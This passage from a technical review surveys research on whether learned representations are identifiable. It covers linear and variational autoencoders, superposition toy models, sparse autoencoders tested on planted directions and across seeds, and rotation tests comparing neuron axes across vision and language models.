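Kunin and colleagues began with a puzzling claim in an earlier paper, that the decoder of a trained linear autoencoder reveals the principal directions. They found that the paper's code trained with an ordinary L2 penalty, which its theorem left out. The theorem has since been retracted. With the penalty, the latent coordinates remain blended, but a singular value decomposition of the decoder does recover the principal directions, because rotating the coordinates doesn't change the decoder's left singular vectors.

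Unequal penalties remove the blending. At the optimum, the coordinate with the weakest penalty encodes the direction with the most variance, the coordinate with the next-weakest penalty encodes the next direction, and so on. This requires the leading variances to be distinct and larger than the penalties. Bao and colleagues also prove that every local minimum is a global one, so gradient descent should eventually find the axes.

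It may take a very long time. Training quickly finds the right subspace and then has to rotate within it, along a valley where the loss hardly changes. The condition number, which compares the steepest and shallowest curvatures, is at least

2(k − 1)(s₁ − sₖ) · Σᵢ (sᵢ − sₖ) / (s₁sₖ),

where s₁ to sₖ are the k leading variances in descending order and i runs from 2 to k − 1. If the variances are 10, 9, …, 1, this bound is about 583. If they are 20, 19, …, 1, it is about 6,170. A loss curve that has flattened out is therefore poor evidence that the coordinates have stopped rotating.

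Bao and colleagues connect unequal penalties to linear VAEs. The noise error derived earlier, Σⱼ σⱼ²‖cⱼ‖², has the form of an L2 penalty on the decoder with a separate strength σⱼ² for each coordinate. A VAE learns these strengths during training.

### When perpendicular effects identify the factors

The VAE results raise the more general question of whether perpendicular effects determine the factors regardless of the method used to find them. Simon and colleagues, whose theorem for independent factors appeared earlier, also cover dependent factors. They replace independence with the condition that each factor has a limited range and every combination of values can occur. Temperature and altitude may be correlated, for example, as long as warm mountains and cold valleys are possible.

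The proof compares two sets of factors that explain the same observations. Once every factor is rescaled to run from zero to one, the map between the two sets takes the unit cube onto itself.

1. The map sends faces to faces and edges to edges. Along an edge, this forces the rotation between the two sets of effect directions to be a signed permutation, and it must be the same one along the whole edge.
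2. One edge leaves each corner in every coordinate direction. At a corner, the rotation therefore doesn't change when any single factor varies.
3. An additional assumption says that it then doesn't change when several factors vary together.
4. Because the functions are analytic, meaning that their derivatives at one point determine them everywhere, the rotation is constant throughout the cube. The two sets of factors then match one to one, up to a separate distortion of each.

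The assumption in step 3 would be hard to check for a real image generator. Simon and colleagues present it, along with orthogonality, as part of the definition of a meaningful factor, not as an empirical property of datasets. The theorem therefore shows that factors of this kind are identifiable, but it gives no reason to expect that the factors people care about are of this kind.

For independent factors, which may have unlimited ranges, the geometry can leave one constant rotation undetermined. We can write the Jacobian as QD, where the columns of Q are the directions of the effects and the diagonal matrix D contains their strengths. A rotation of the factors keeps their effects perpendicular if it mixes only factors whose strengths are equal everywhere. If the rotation also leaves the latent distribution unchanged, we cannot detect it from the observations. Two Gaussian factors of equal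 strength are the standard example, which is why the theorem allows at most one Gaussian factor. This limit is stricter than necessary in the linear case, where Gaussian factors with effects of unequal strength are identifiable.

Simon and colleagues tested orthogonality separately from independence by training 720 normalizing flows on worlds with three, six or nine factors. Normalizing flows are invertible networks trained to match the data distribution. They can use the same Gaussian prior as a VAE but have no noise that favors perpendicular effects. Ordinary flows fitted the data well but did not recover the factors. Flows with a penalty for non-orthogonal Jacobians often recovered them almost perfectly, whether or not the factors were independent.

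They also removed the preference from a β-VAE by letting a flow shape its noise. Over ten seeds, the average MIG fell from 0.11 to 0.04 on dSprites and from 0.23 to 0.06 on 3DShapes. This agrees with the earlier control with correlated noise. Zietlow and colleagues measured a much higher MIG of 0.60 for the unmodified β-VAE on 3DShapes, so it is safest to compare methods within a single experiment.

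Simon and colleagues consider mixing maps that preserve angles, when the analyst knows the region that the latent variables fill. They prove that in three or more dimensions, if this region is bounded and has no holes, the latent variables can usually be recovered up to the region's rigid symmetries. A cube's symmetries are the signed permutations of its axes, while a cylinder's include every rotation about its axis. A ball is an exception, because some nonlinear angle-preserving maps also carry it onto itself.

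## Do sparse variables get their own directions, and can those be found?

In the image sets that VAE researchers use, a handful of factors all vary in every image. But many variables that a network might represent are sparse, meaning they are zero nearly all the time. For example, almost no sentence mentions a particular person, place or chemical. There can be far more sparse variables than a layer has neurons, but the layer can still hold them in superposition by giving each one a direction that is not orthogonal to the others. A variable can then have its own direction without any neuron corresponding to it.

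### Two variables in one number

Suppose a layer must store two independent variables, z₁ and z₂, in a single number, h. If both are standard Gaussians and h is a weighted sum of them, the perpendicular sum is independent of h, so no decoder can recover anything about it. The total squared error is therefore 1 whether h stores z₁, z₂ or a blend of the two.

Now suppose each variable is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise uniform between zero and one. One option is to store z₁ and always guess the average for z₂. Another is to store h = z₁ − z₂, then read z₁ from ReLU(h) and z₂ from ReLU(−h). The second makes errors only when both variables are nonzero.

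| Chance p that a variable is active | Error when h = z₁ | Error when h = z₁ − z₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.003 |
| Any p | p/3 − p²/4 | p²/3 |

Sharing the number is better whenever p is below 4/7. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues found the same kind of switch in trained networks. Their autoencoder compresses z to h = Wz and reconstructs it as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), with larger penalties for errors on more important variables. When it had two dimensions for five variables that were always active, it stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each variable was zero 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. Without the output ReLU, the network never stored more variables than it had dimensions, however sparse they were.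 (A later paper, *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (2026), sets out to prove how much superposition helps in this model.)

As in many toy models, the network received the variables directly. The experiment therefore shows how a network arranges sparse variables it has to reconstruct, but not whether it would find them in mixed observations.

### Directions without neurons

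The hidden layer of this autoencoder has no activation function, so it has the same rotation symmetry as the linear layers in earlier sections. The output depends on W only through WᵀW, which determines the angles between the variables' directions but not their angles to the neurons, so the pentagon can have any orientation.

Elhage and colleagues removed this freedom by applying a ReLU to the hidden layer as well. They gave the network five neurons for ten variables of decreasing importance. At each level of sparsity, they trained 1,000 copies and examined the one with the lowest loss.

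| Chance that a variable is active | What the five neurons carry |
|---|---|
| Above about 0.5 | One variable each |
| About 0.2 to 0.5 | Three carry one variable each, and two share three variables |
| 0.15 | Two carry one variable each, and three share five variables |
| 0.05 to 0.08 | Every neuron carries several variables |
| Below about 0.04 | Each variable has its own pair of neurons |

Five neurons form ten pairs, one for each variable. Sparsity gave more variables a direction but made single neurons less informative. Neurons aligned one-to-one with variables when the variables were active often and the network had capacity to represent only a few of them.

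Elhage and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this version of the model, because copying an input does not require the hidden ReLU. If the hidden layer has a bias, the network shifts every neuron into its positive range, where the ReLU has no effect. They therefore also trained networks to output the absolute value of each input, which does require the ReLU. With six neurons for three variables, each variable got two neurons, one for positive values and one for negative.

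### What a classifier leaves recoverable

Zhou and Klindt prove that, in a network trained only to predict labels, the layer as a whole can determine the variables even if single neurons don't follow them. This result is separate from their theorem about non-negative neurons and energy.

Let z have n entries, of which at most k are nonzero. The label probabilities depend on z only through A\*z, where the measurement matrix A\* has fewer rows than columns. With 16 variables and eight rows, for example, they depend only on eight weighted sums of the variables. The theorem requires the spark of A\*, the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent, to be greater than 2k.

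For example, if the columns are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), any two are linearly independent but the three together are not, so the spark is 3. That is enough for k = 1 but not for k = 2, because setting the first two variables to one gives the same measurements as setting only the third to one.

The learner trains an encoder and a linear classifier U together. If the layer has at least as many neurons as A\* has independent rows, the part of the representation that affects the classifier is linear at the optimum. We can write it as Az, and the classifier's scores match the true ones:

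UA = U\*A\*,

where U\* turns the measurements into the true scores. If Av = 0 for some vector v, then U\*A\*v = 0. Since U\* has independent columns, A\*v = 0 as well. The two matrices have the same rank, so their null spaces, the sets of vectors they send to zero, have the same dimension and must be identical.

The encoder therefore loses exactly the information that the measurements lose. A also satisfies the spark condition, so each representation has a single k-sparse explanation, as the second section showed for dictionary learning. Practical methods minimize the sum of absolute values instead of counting nonzero entries, and they need a stronger condition called the null space property. A inherits this property too, because the property depends only on the null space.

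Zhou and Klindt tested this with 16 non-negative variables, eight neurons and 64 classes. One, two or three variables were active at a time. They then tried to recover z in three ways:

- An ordinary linear readout reached an R² of about 0.5, as one would expect from eight numbers that carry 16 variables.
- The Lasso, which looks for a sparse vector that reproduces the activations, was nearly perfect at all three levels of sparsity.
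- Dictionary learning, which sees only the activations and has to estimate A as well as z, reached an MCC of about 0.86 with one active variable and declined clearly with two or three.

The theorem covers the second method but not the third, because it guarantees that z is unique when A is known, and an interpretability researcher doesn't know A. But at k = 1, the data contained enough information to find the directions, and the dictionary-learning algorithm still fell short. With one active variable, every activation vector lies on one of 16 rays, so a plot of the vectors' directions would show 16 points.

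Two features of the experiment limit what we can infer about deep networks. The encoder was a single matrix applied directly to z, so it did not have to undo a nonlinear mixing map. The task, rather than a shortage of neurons, caused the compression. Zhou and Klindt prove that when there are fewer neurons than independent measurements, the best encoder is generally nonlinear. In tests with eight measurements, a nonlinear encoder beat a linear one when the layer had two, four or six neurons, and the two did equally well with eight or ten. The toy autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues packs variables together because it has too few dimensions, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to that kind of superposition.

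### Sparse autoencoders on planted directions

The usual tool for finding directions in language models is the sparse autoencoder. It takes an activation vector h from the model, computes a much longer vector a = σ(W_enc h + b_enc) that is mostly zeros, and reconstructs h as W_dec a + b_dec. Each column of W_dec is a direction in the model's activation space, and researchers read it as a feature. The original version uses a ReLU for σ and minimizes

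‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σⱼ |aⱼ|.

TopK versions drop the penalty and keep only the k largest entries of a. BatchTopK applies the same limit on average over a batch, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each entry.

A sparse autoencoder returns a full set of directions whatever we train it on. If the activations followed a symmetric Gaussian distribution, rotating the whole dictionary would leave the expected loss unchanged, so the directions would reflect only the initial weights and the sample. Getting a dictionary is therefore no evidence of sparse variables. The most direct way to check whether the method finds the directions of real sparse variables is to test it on data with planted directions.

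In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built synthetic data from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active in each sample. They gave the autoencoders the right number of features and the right sparsity. When all directions were equally common, a TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered only three of the 3,200, counting a direction as recovered if some learned direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders also recovered almost none. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka still explained about 67% of the variance, which many researchers would accept as a reasonable reconstruction.

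TopK's success shows that the true directions could be recovered from the data. It succeeded even though the true number of active features varied between samples, so its limit of 20 was wrong for about nine in ten of them. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the strict limit leaves less room for alternative solutions.

When some directions were far more common than others, as seems likely in real models, TopK sparse autoencoders recovered 43% of the directions and the other three types recovered 7% to 9%. All four types explained about 71% of the variance, and almost all the directions they found were among the most common. Missing a rare direction adds so little to the average error that a sparse autoencoder can leave it out.

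Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, planted sparse variables in a smaller world and recovered their directions almost perfectly when the L1 penalty was in a suitable range and the autoencoder had enough features. Larger benchmarks add complications such as correlated variables. In *SynthSAEBench*, whose standard model has 16,384 planted directions, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) also found that good reconstruction does not guarantee good features. One type of autoencoder, based on an algorithm called matching pursuit, improved its reconstructions by exploiting the overlap between planted directions without learning the directions themselves. The MCC in *SynthSAEBench* compares directions by cosine similarity, according to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), whereas the MCC in earlier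 sections compares the values of variables.

Real language models have no planted directions, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinarily trained autoencoders with two restricted baselines, using activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. The first baseline kept the decoder directions at their random starting values. The second let each direction move but kept its cosine similarity with its starting value at 0.8 or above. The second baseline and the ordinary autoencoders scored 0.87 and 0.90 respectively for interpretability, 0.69 and 0.72 for detecting concepts with few features, and 0.73 and 0.72 for targeted edits of the model's knowledge.

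These figures are less damaging to sparse autoencoders than they sound. The second baseline can still learn a good deal about the model, because a cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by up to 37 degrees. Among 73,728 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the closest one to a given target typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.09 with it, and turning that direction 37 degrees toward the target can raise the similarity to about 0.67. The fully frozen decoder did worse. With JumpReLU it explained 58% of the variance, compared with 85% after ordinary training, and with BatchTopK it scored about 0.6 on targeted edits. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the evaluation methods, not as a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

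### Dictionaries that change with the seed

Without planted directions to compare against, we can still check whether two training runs agree. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. The runs shared only 30% of their features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activation space, but that we should not treat it as a complete list of what the model uses.

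In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) studied which features fail to recur. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2, using the same data in the same order, and counted how often each feature reappeared with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. They call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it does so in at most 5%. The next table compares types of autoencoder with similar numbers of active features.

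| Autoencoder | Active features | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 72% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62% | 3.4% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.7% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.8% |

The reconstruction depended mostly on stable features. Removing some of them damaged it much more than removing four times as many unstable features, a ratio that roughly compensates for how rarely unstable features are active. Unstable features tended to respond to fragments of words or to punctuation. Longer training reduced their share, but it levelled off at about 8% after ten billion tokens.

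Individual unstable features did not recur, but the subspace they spanned largely did. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with planted directions. They placed 100 directions in 32 dimensions, 20 of them confined to a single plane, and activated eight at a time. The autoencoders recovered the 80 unconfined directions almost perfectly in every run. Features for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, which is no better than chance, since two random directions in a plane pass the 0.7 threshold just as often.

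The plane causes trouble because any three directions in it are linearly dependent. The spark is therefore at most 3, so the spark condition no longer guarantees a unique sparse explanation once two variables can be active together. This resembles the Gaussian pair in a partly symmetric world, where the data determine a plane but not the axes within it. Gerasimov and colleagues say this is one possible cause of instability and may not account for every unstable feature in a language model.

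Agreement between seeds shows that the result isn't arbitrary, but not that it's correct. A penalty with a single optimum gives the same answer every time, even if that answer blends several variables, as can happen when an energy penalty is applied to Laplace variables. TopK and BatchTopK were equally stable on GPT-2, but when Korznikov and colleagues tested them on data with planted directions, one found nearly every direction and the other almost none. The most stable type in the table also explained the least variance.

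### Features from untrained networks

Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, after replacing the models' weights with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance. They scored each feature by having one language model describe the text that activates it, then having a language model use the description to judge which marked words activate the feature. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped. The gap was wider in the smallest model.

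The control was a trained model that received a new Gaussian vector for each occurrence of a word instead of the word's embedding. Its scores were close to chance. The method therefore responds to structure in its input, but that structure need not come from training.

Text is very sparse, since each position contains exactly one of tens of thousands of tokens. An embedding matrix, even a random one, maps each token to a fixed direction. Multiplying by further random weights preserves this sparse structure, because if x = Dz for a sparse z, then Wx = (WD)z has the same sparse variables with new directions. A sparse autoencoder can then find features that respond to particular words. Heap and colleagues found that most features in the random models responded to one or a few tokens, whereas features in the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers.

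Random networks may also make data look sparser. In a toy test, sparse autoencoders needed far fewer active features to reconstruct data with planted sparse variables than to reconstruct Gaussian data, but the difference nearly vanished after both datasets passed through a random two-layer ReLU network. A sparse and accurate reconstruction of a layer is therefore weak evidence that the layer's inputs contained sparse variables.

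Heap and colleagues claim only that average interpretability scores can miss the difference between trained and random models. Other measures detect it, such as the variety of tokens that activate a feature and the agreement between seeds. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a randomly initialized GPT-2, the share of stable features fell sharply, although many features still had high interpretability scores. The share may have fallen because GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and the autoencoders had only 16,384 features, so different runs could group the tokens differently.

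### How many samples it takes to find a direction

Networks also seem to find non-Gaussian directions in their inputs during training, without a separate tool to search for them afterwards. *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks* (2022) studied fully connected networks, whose architecture doesn't treat neighbouring pixels as related. As these networks learned to classify synthetic images, the images' non-Gaussian structure triggered a change in which neurons came to respond to small patches.

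Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025), in *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*, calculated how much data finding such a direction takes. In their model, the inputs have d dimensions and look like a symmetric Gaussian in every direction except one. The inputs are whitened, so principal component analysis can't find that direction.

The target is hard to find because a random starting direction is almost perpendicular to it, with a cosine similarity α of about 1/√d. As the second section showed, the excess kurtosis of a blend depends on the fourth powers of its weights. If the target has excess kurtosis κ, the starting direction has only α⁴κ, or about κ/d². An average over n samples has a sampling error of about 1/√n, so a learner that evaluates its starting direction on one large batch needs on the order of d⁴ samples to distinguish this excess kurtosis from noise.

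| Method | Samples needed | For d = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | d | 100 |
| Best efficient algorithms | d² | 10,000 |
| Stochastic gradient descent, one new sample per step | d³ | 1,000,000 |
| FastICA from a random start | d⁴ | 100,000,000 |

The table ignores constants and logarithmic factors. Ricci and colleagues prove that gradient descent can reach d² if the measure of non-Gaussianity suits the data and the loss is smoothed by averaging over directions far from the current one. Excess kurtosis works in their model, but FastICA's two usual functions do not. If the target is Gaussian, κ is zero and no amount of data is enough.

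By the same calculation, very sparse variables should be easier to find. A variable that is active 1% of the time, and has Gaussian values when active, has an excess kurtosis of 297, compared with −2 for a variable that takes two opposite values equally often. At d = 100, the size of the signal at the start is 0.03 for the sparse variable and 0.0002 for the two-valued one. The sample must still be large enough to include a fair number of active cases.

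Natural images are strongly non-Gaussian in this sense. On patches of photographs from ImageNet, FastICA made no progress with 2d samples but found non-Gaussian directions with 2d², far fewer samples than the theory requires. Ricci and colleagues also tracked the first layers of three convolutional networks during training on ImageNet. The excess kurtosis of the filters' outputs started near zero and rose sharply between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. They followed the filters themselves in AlexNet, where edge detectors began to form during that rise.

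## Do the coordinates of large trained networks mean more than random directions?

Nobody knows which variables generated the photographs and text that large networks learn from, so researchers can't check whether a network's coordinates match them. Instead, they compare networks with one another. If training leaves a layer's coordinates arbitrary, the neurons of one network should match those of another no better than random directions do.

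*Shared Representational Geometry Across Neural Networks* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) found that different networks often learn the same representation up to rotation. They trained 40 image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs, and used orthogonal matrices to align networks of the same kind. In the last hidden layer of the simpler networks, a single shared representation, rotated differently for each network, explained about 90% of the variance. But reordering the neurons is also an orthogonal transformation, so we can't tell from a good fit whether the networks share their axes.

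### Rotating one of two networks

Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, test whether the coordinates of trained networks mean more than random directions. They give two networks the same inputs, match neurons whose responses are correlated, and record the average correlation. They then multiply one network's responses by Q^α, where Q is a random rotation and α rises from 0 to 1, and match the neurons again. Rotation preserves every distance between responses, so if the average correlation falls, the fall must be due to the change of coordinates.

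Suppose each network has one neuron for position and one for colour, and the two variables are independent. Rotating one network by 45 degrees lowers the average match from 1 to 0.71. If the two networks had unrelated random axes instead, the average score over many such pairs would be about 0.90, the two-dimensional chance level from the first section, and further rotation would not change it, whatever the value of α.

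Networks of different sizes need a more flexible matching rule. The simplest rule pairs each neuron with its best partner, but a wide network then looks similar to almost everything. For example, if one network contains copies of all the neurons of two unrelated networks, each of them matches it perfectly. Khosla and Williams instead choose non-negative weights P that maximize

Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ · corr(xᵢ, yⱼ),

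where every neuron in the same network receives the same total weight. In the example, this score is only 50%.

The match between image classifiers fell steadily as the rotation increased, in both early and late layers. This happened with networks that differed only in their random seed, with two different architectures, and with networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Khosla and Williams concluded that networks converge on similar, though not identical, axes. They suggested that ReLUs might be the cause, because ReLUs act on each neuron separately.

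Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to the brain in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*. They found consistent axes across individuals, across networks with different architectures and learning objectives, and between brains and networks trained on the same kind of sensory input. These axes also had practical advantages, such as fewer active neurons. The full study appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026.

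*Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* (Srivastava, Williams and colleagues, 2025) tested whether shared axes help with the task itself by training 180 networks on CIFAR-10. Some had to match the axes of a reference network in a particular layer, while others had to avoid them. For every layer, the networks that matched the reference classified images more accurately. This fits the idea that some axes suit the task better, but imitating a trained network also passes on what that network has learned, and the score used for training depends on the overall geometry as well as the axes. A better control would be to train networks to imitate a rotated copy of the reference.

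### Why rotation can do harm without a unique basis

Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, reached a conclusion that seems to conflict with these results. They started with a small image network that classified 92% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. They applied a random rotation to the first layer just before its activation function, froze that layer, and retrained the others. They then did the same with the second layer, and so on. Despite the retraining, the error rose about as much as it did when the frozen layers had random weights.

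Later layers can't always undo such a rotation. Suppose two neurons receive p and −p before a ReLU. The first passes on the positive values of p and the second passes on the size of the negative values, so no information is lost. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees gives (0, −√2p). After the ReLU, both outputs are zero whenever p is positive, so no later layer can recover the positive values.

When Brown and colleagues matched the neurons of independently trained networks one to one, the correlation was far from perfect and hardly changed as they made the networks up to 32 times wider. At all but the narrowest widths, untrained networks matched each other better than trained ones did. Earlier work had suggested that wide networks become nearly identical apart from the order of their neurons, because averaging two networks' weights after reordering the neurons loses little accuracy. But Brown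 and colleagues found that averaging also works better in wider networks without reordering, so its success is weak evidence that the neurons match.

These results are compatible with those of Khosla and Williams. A random rotation can be harmful even if many other bases work equally well, and each training run may find a different one. If only a minority of neurons recur across runs, the match between runs will be far from perfect but still better than after a rotation.

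The two studies also use different baselines. Khosla and Williams compare a pair of trained networks with a rotated version of the same pair, while Brown and colleagues compare a trained pair with an untrained one. Training changes the geometry as well as the axes. Neurons in an untrained network may respond mainly to a few strong patterns in the input, such as overall brightness, and so be easy to match. Training could spread the responses over more dimensions, which would lower the raw match, and also make the remaining match depend more on the axes.

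Brown and colleagues also found that when two networks shared two frozen early blocks, the neurons in their later layers matched much better, both in a convolutional network and in an image transformer. Part of a layer's basis therefore seems to come from earlier layers.

### When neurons have to match

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, prove that neurons must match between two ReLU networks if the networks' pre-ReLU values at two adjacent layers agree up to an invertible linear map and a constant shift. Each neuron in one network then equals a neuron in the other up to a nonzero factor, provided that its pre-ReLU value crosses zero on the data and the next layer uses it.

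The proof relies on the bend in the ReLU. As the input to neuron j passes through zero, the next layer's values change slope. A linear map between the networks cannot remove that bend or move it to other inputs, so the second network needs a neuron that is zero on exactly the same inputs. Since the two layers are linearly related, that neuron must be proportional to neuron j.

The theorem also gives a minimum share of matching neurons. If no network of the given design can solve the task with fewer than m used neurons in a layer of width d, at least m/d of the neurons match. For example, if the task requires 60 neurons in a layer of 100, at least 60% match. If the layer becomes 32 times wider but the task still requires only 60 neurons, the guaranteed share falls below 2%. This is one reason the theorem doesn't contradict what Brown and colleagues saw in very wide networks.

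Yamins and Nayebi also prove that if two minimal solutions to a hard task agree linearly at the last layer, they agree at every earlier layer. They prove versions of the theorem that allow for errors too, because real networks agree only approximately.

### Twelve language models

A transformer's residual stream has no activation function that acts on each coordinate, so this theorem does not predict matching coordinates there. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) applied the rotation test to the residual stream in 12 models from six families. Three of these were Mamba models, which are not transformers but have a similar main activation vector.

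They gave the models 627 sentences and averaged each model's activations over the tokens in each sentence. They matched each coordinate of one model to the coordinate of another with the highest absolute correlation on some of the sentences, then measured the correlation on held-out sentences. They compared Pythia-160M with the 11 other models and with a second Pythia-160M trained from a different seed. The average correlation on the held-out sentences was 0.27 in the models' own coordinates and 0.25 after a random rotation. It was higher in the models' own coordinates for all 12 pairs of models, by an average of 0.021 (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.027).

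The effect is consistent but small. Random directions do almost as well as the models' own coordinates, so most of the match comes from shared geometry. The 12 pairs are not independent replications, because they all include Pythia-160M and several of the other models belong to the same family.

The next comparison used recordings of people reading the same sentences in a brain scanner in place of one of the models. The targets were voxels, small volumes of tissue that each contain many neurons, in the brain's language network. In one experiment, rotating the models' coordinates lowered the average correlation by 17%, from 0.065 to 0.054. In the other, it fell by 27%, from 0.071 to 0.052. The correlations are low partly because the recordings are noisy. Even for the selected voxels, responses to the same sentences in different sessions had average correlations of 0.089 and 0.131.

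De Varda and colleagues also tested how well single coordinates follow linguistic features. Some features were yes-or-no labels, such as whether an invented word has a correct ending. Others were people's ratings, such as how strongly a word relates to touch or how pleasant it is.

| Target | Own coordinates minus rotated | Positive differences |
|---|---|---|
| Other language models | 0.021 | 12 of 12 |
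| Brain, first experiment | 0.011 | 12 of 12 |
| Brain, second experiment | 0.019 | 12 of 12 |
| Word endings | 0.038 | 11 of 12 |
| Syntax | 0.018 | 12 of 12 |
| Category membership | 0.046 | 10 of 12 |
| Perceptual ratings | 0.054 | 11 of 12 |
| Emotional ratings | 0.032 | 9 of 12 |

A few extremely large coordinates, of the kind that Adam produces, could create such differences on their own. A rotation mixes a share of them into every new coordinate, where they could dominate the other values and worsen the match, even if all the other original coordinates were arbitrary.

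Two steps in the analysis reduce this risk. De Varda and colleagues excluded the first token of each sentence and any final punctuation, because these tokens often had activations orders of magnitude larger than the rest and had inflated the results. They also gave every coordinate the same variance. If they did this before rotating, as it appears, no single coordinate could dominate the mixtures. Repeating the test without the outlier coordinates would have been a more direct check, but they did not do this. When they counted only positive correlations as matches, most conclusions held, but the result of the second brain experiment became marginal. They attribute that change to the late layers of one GPT-2 model, where all the coordinates share a common component.

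### How far the coordinates are from the best ones

De Varda and colleagues also searched for the rotation that gives the best match on held-out data. This rotation gave a better match than the models' own coordinates for every model and target. The margin was wide when the targets were other models or linguistic features, and smaller when the target was the brain. They therefore call the coordinates "partially canonical". In the earlier work on vision networks and sensory cortex, the original axes were much closer to the best rotation.

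One rotation per layer worked for all the linguistic features at once, with average correlations between 0.58 and 0.78. This is not very surprising, because the features comprise only 23 labels and ratings, while even the smallest models have 768 coordinates. A rotation can give each feature its own coordinate if the features' directions are nearly perpendicular. The result shows that the features have their own directions, but it does not show that the model has one correct set of axes.

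De Varda and colleagues also found that when they trained linear readouts to predict the features from the models' own coordinates, a few coordinates received much of the weight. In every model, the weights were more concentrated than after random rotations.

They also tracked the effect during training, using pairs of Pythia models with different seeds at five sizes and 29 checkpoints. The difference between original and rotated coordinates averaged 0.003 before training, indistinguishable from zero, and 0.014 by the end, so architecture alone explains little of the effect. Most of the increase came after the first 30,000 of 143,000 steps.

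In all but the smallest models, the match peaked after 500 to 2,000 steps, then dropped and only partly recovered, both in the original coordinates and after rotation. Yet the gap between the original and rotated matches kept growing. Two networks can thus match less well than they did earlier in training while their match depends more on the axes. Reconciling the results of Brown and colleagues with those of Khosla and Williams requires this combination, although the evidence for it here comes from language models rather than image classifiers.

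The cause is still unclear. De Varda and colleagues suggest that a coordinate of the residual stream may get its behaviour from a few neurons inside the layers that write to it. Those neurons have activation functions, so they can recur across models, and Adam may encourage this because it scales each output weight's update separately. Nobody has tested this explanation yet. The 12 models also learned from broadly similar text, so the comparison can't separate the effects of shared data, activation functions and optimizers.

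Low neuron-by-neuron matching scores are ambiguous too. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) points out that two networks in superposition may hold the same features but arrange them differently across neurons, which lowers the score.

### Agreement between runs and agreement with the truth

Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, separate two claims that are easy to confuse. A representation is statistically identifiable if any two optimal training runs f and f′ agree up to an allowed transformation T and a small error ε:

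‖f − T ∘ f′‖ ≤ ε.

It is structurally identifiable if every optimal run agrees in the same way with the latent variables u that generated the data:

‖T ∘ f − u‖ ≤ ε.

If all runs agree with u, they also agree with each other, up to a somewhat larger error. But runs can agree with each other without agreeing with u. Suppose networks learn to output |p + c| from position p and colour c. The smallest ReLU network with one hidden layer has one neuron for p + c and another for −(p + c). Every minimal solution contains this pair, so runs that find one agree perfectly, but neither neuron follows position or colour alone.

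Rotation tests between networks therefore provide evidence only of statistical identifiability. Tests with linguistic features come closer to measuring structural identifiability because they use a standard from outside the networks. But researchers chose those features because they are meaningful to people, and nobody knows whether they are the variables that generated the text.

Nelson and colleagues also measured how well independently trained networks agree under different transformations. The table gives the distance that remains between two networks' representations after each transformation, as a fraction of the representation's diameter.

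| Allowed transformation | Two Pythia-160M runs | Two ResNet-18 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering the neurons | 0.219 | 0.382 |
| ICA on each network | 0.202 | 0.312 |
| Best rotation and scaling | 0.150 | 0.206 |
| Best linear map | 0.131 | 0.175 |

ICA found axes in these networks that are more reproducible than the neurons. It closed 25% of the gap between reordering and rotation for Pythia and 40% for ResNet-18, and it chose each network's axes without using the other network. The non-Gaussian structure of the activations therefore contains some information about axes that the networks share.

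To test whether such axes match the true factors, Nelson and colleagues applied ICA to ordinary autoencoders trained on four image sets with known factors. The average modularity score, which measures the extent to which each coordinate encodes a single factor, rose from 0.39 to 0.65, compared with 0.59 for a β-VAE. These are best-case figures, because they used the true factors to select the training settings. The gain was large on 3DShapes, from 0.34 to 0.79, but tiny on photographs of a real robot arm, from 0.42 to 0.44.

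Like linear ICA, their theorem about recovering planted factors requires independent, non-Gaussian factors. It also requires a mixing map that roughly preserves distances.

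## How can a synthetic world make theories of abstraction disagree?

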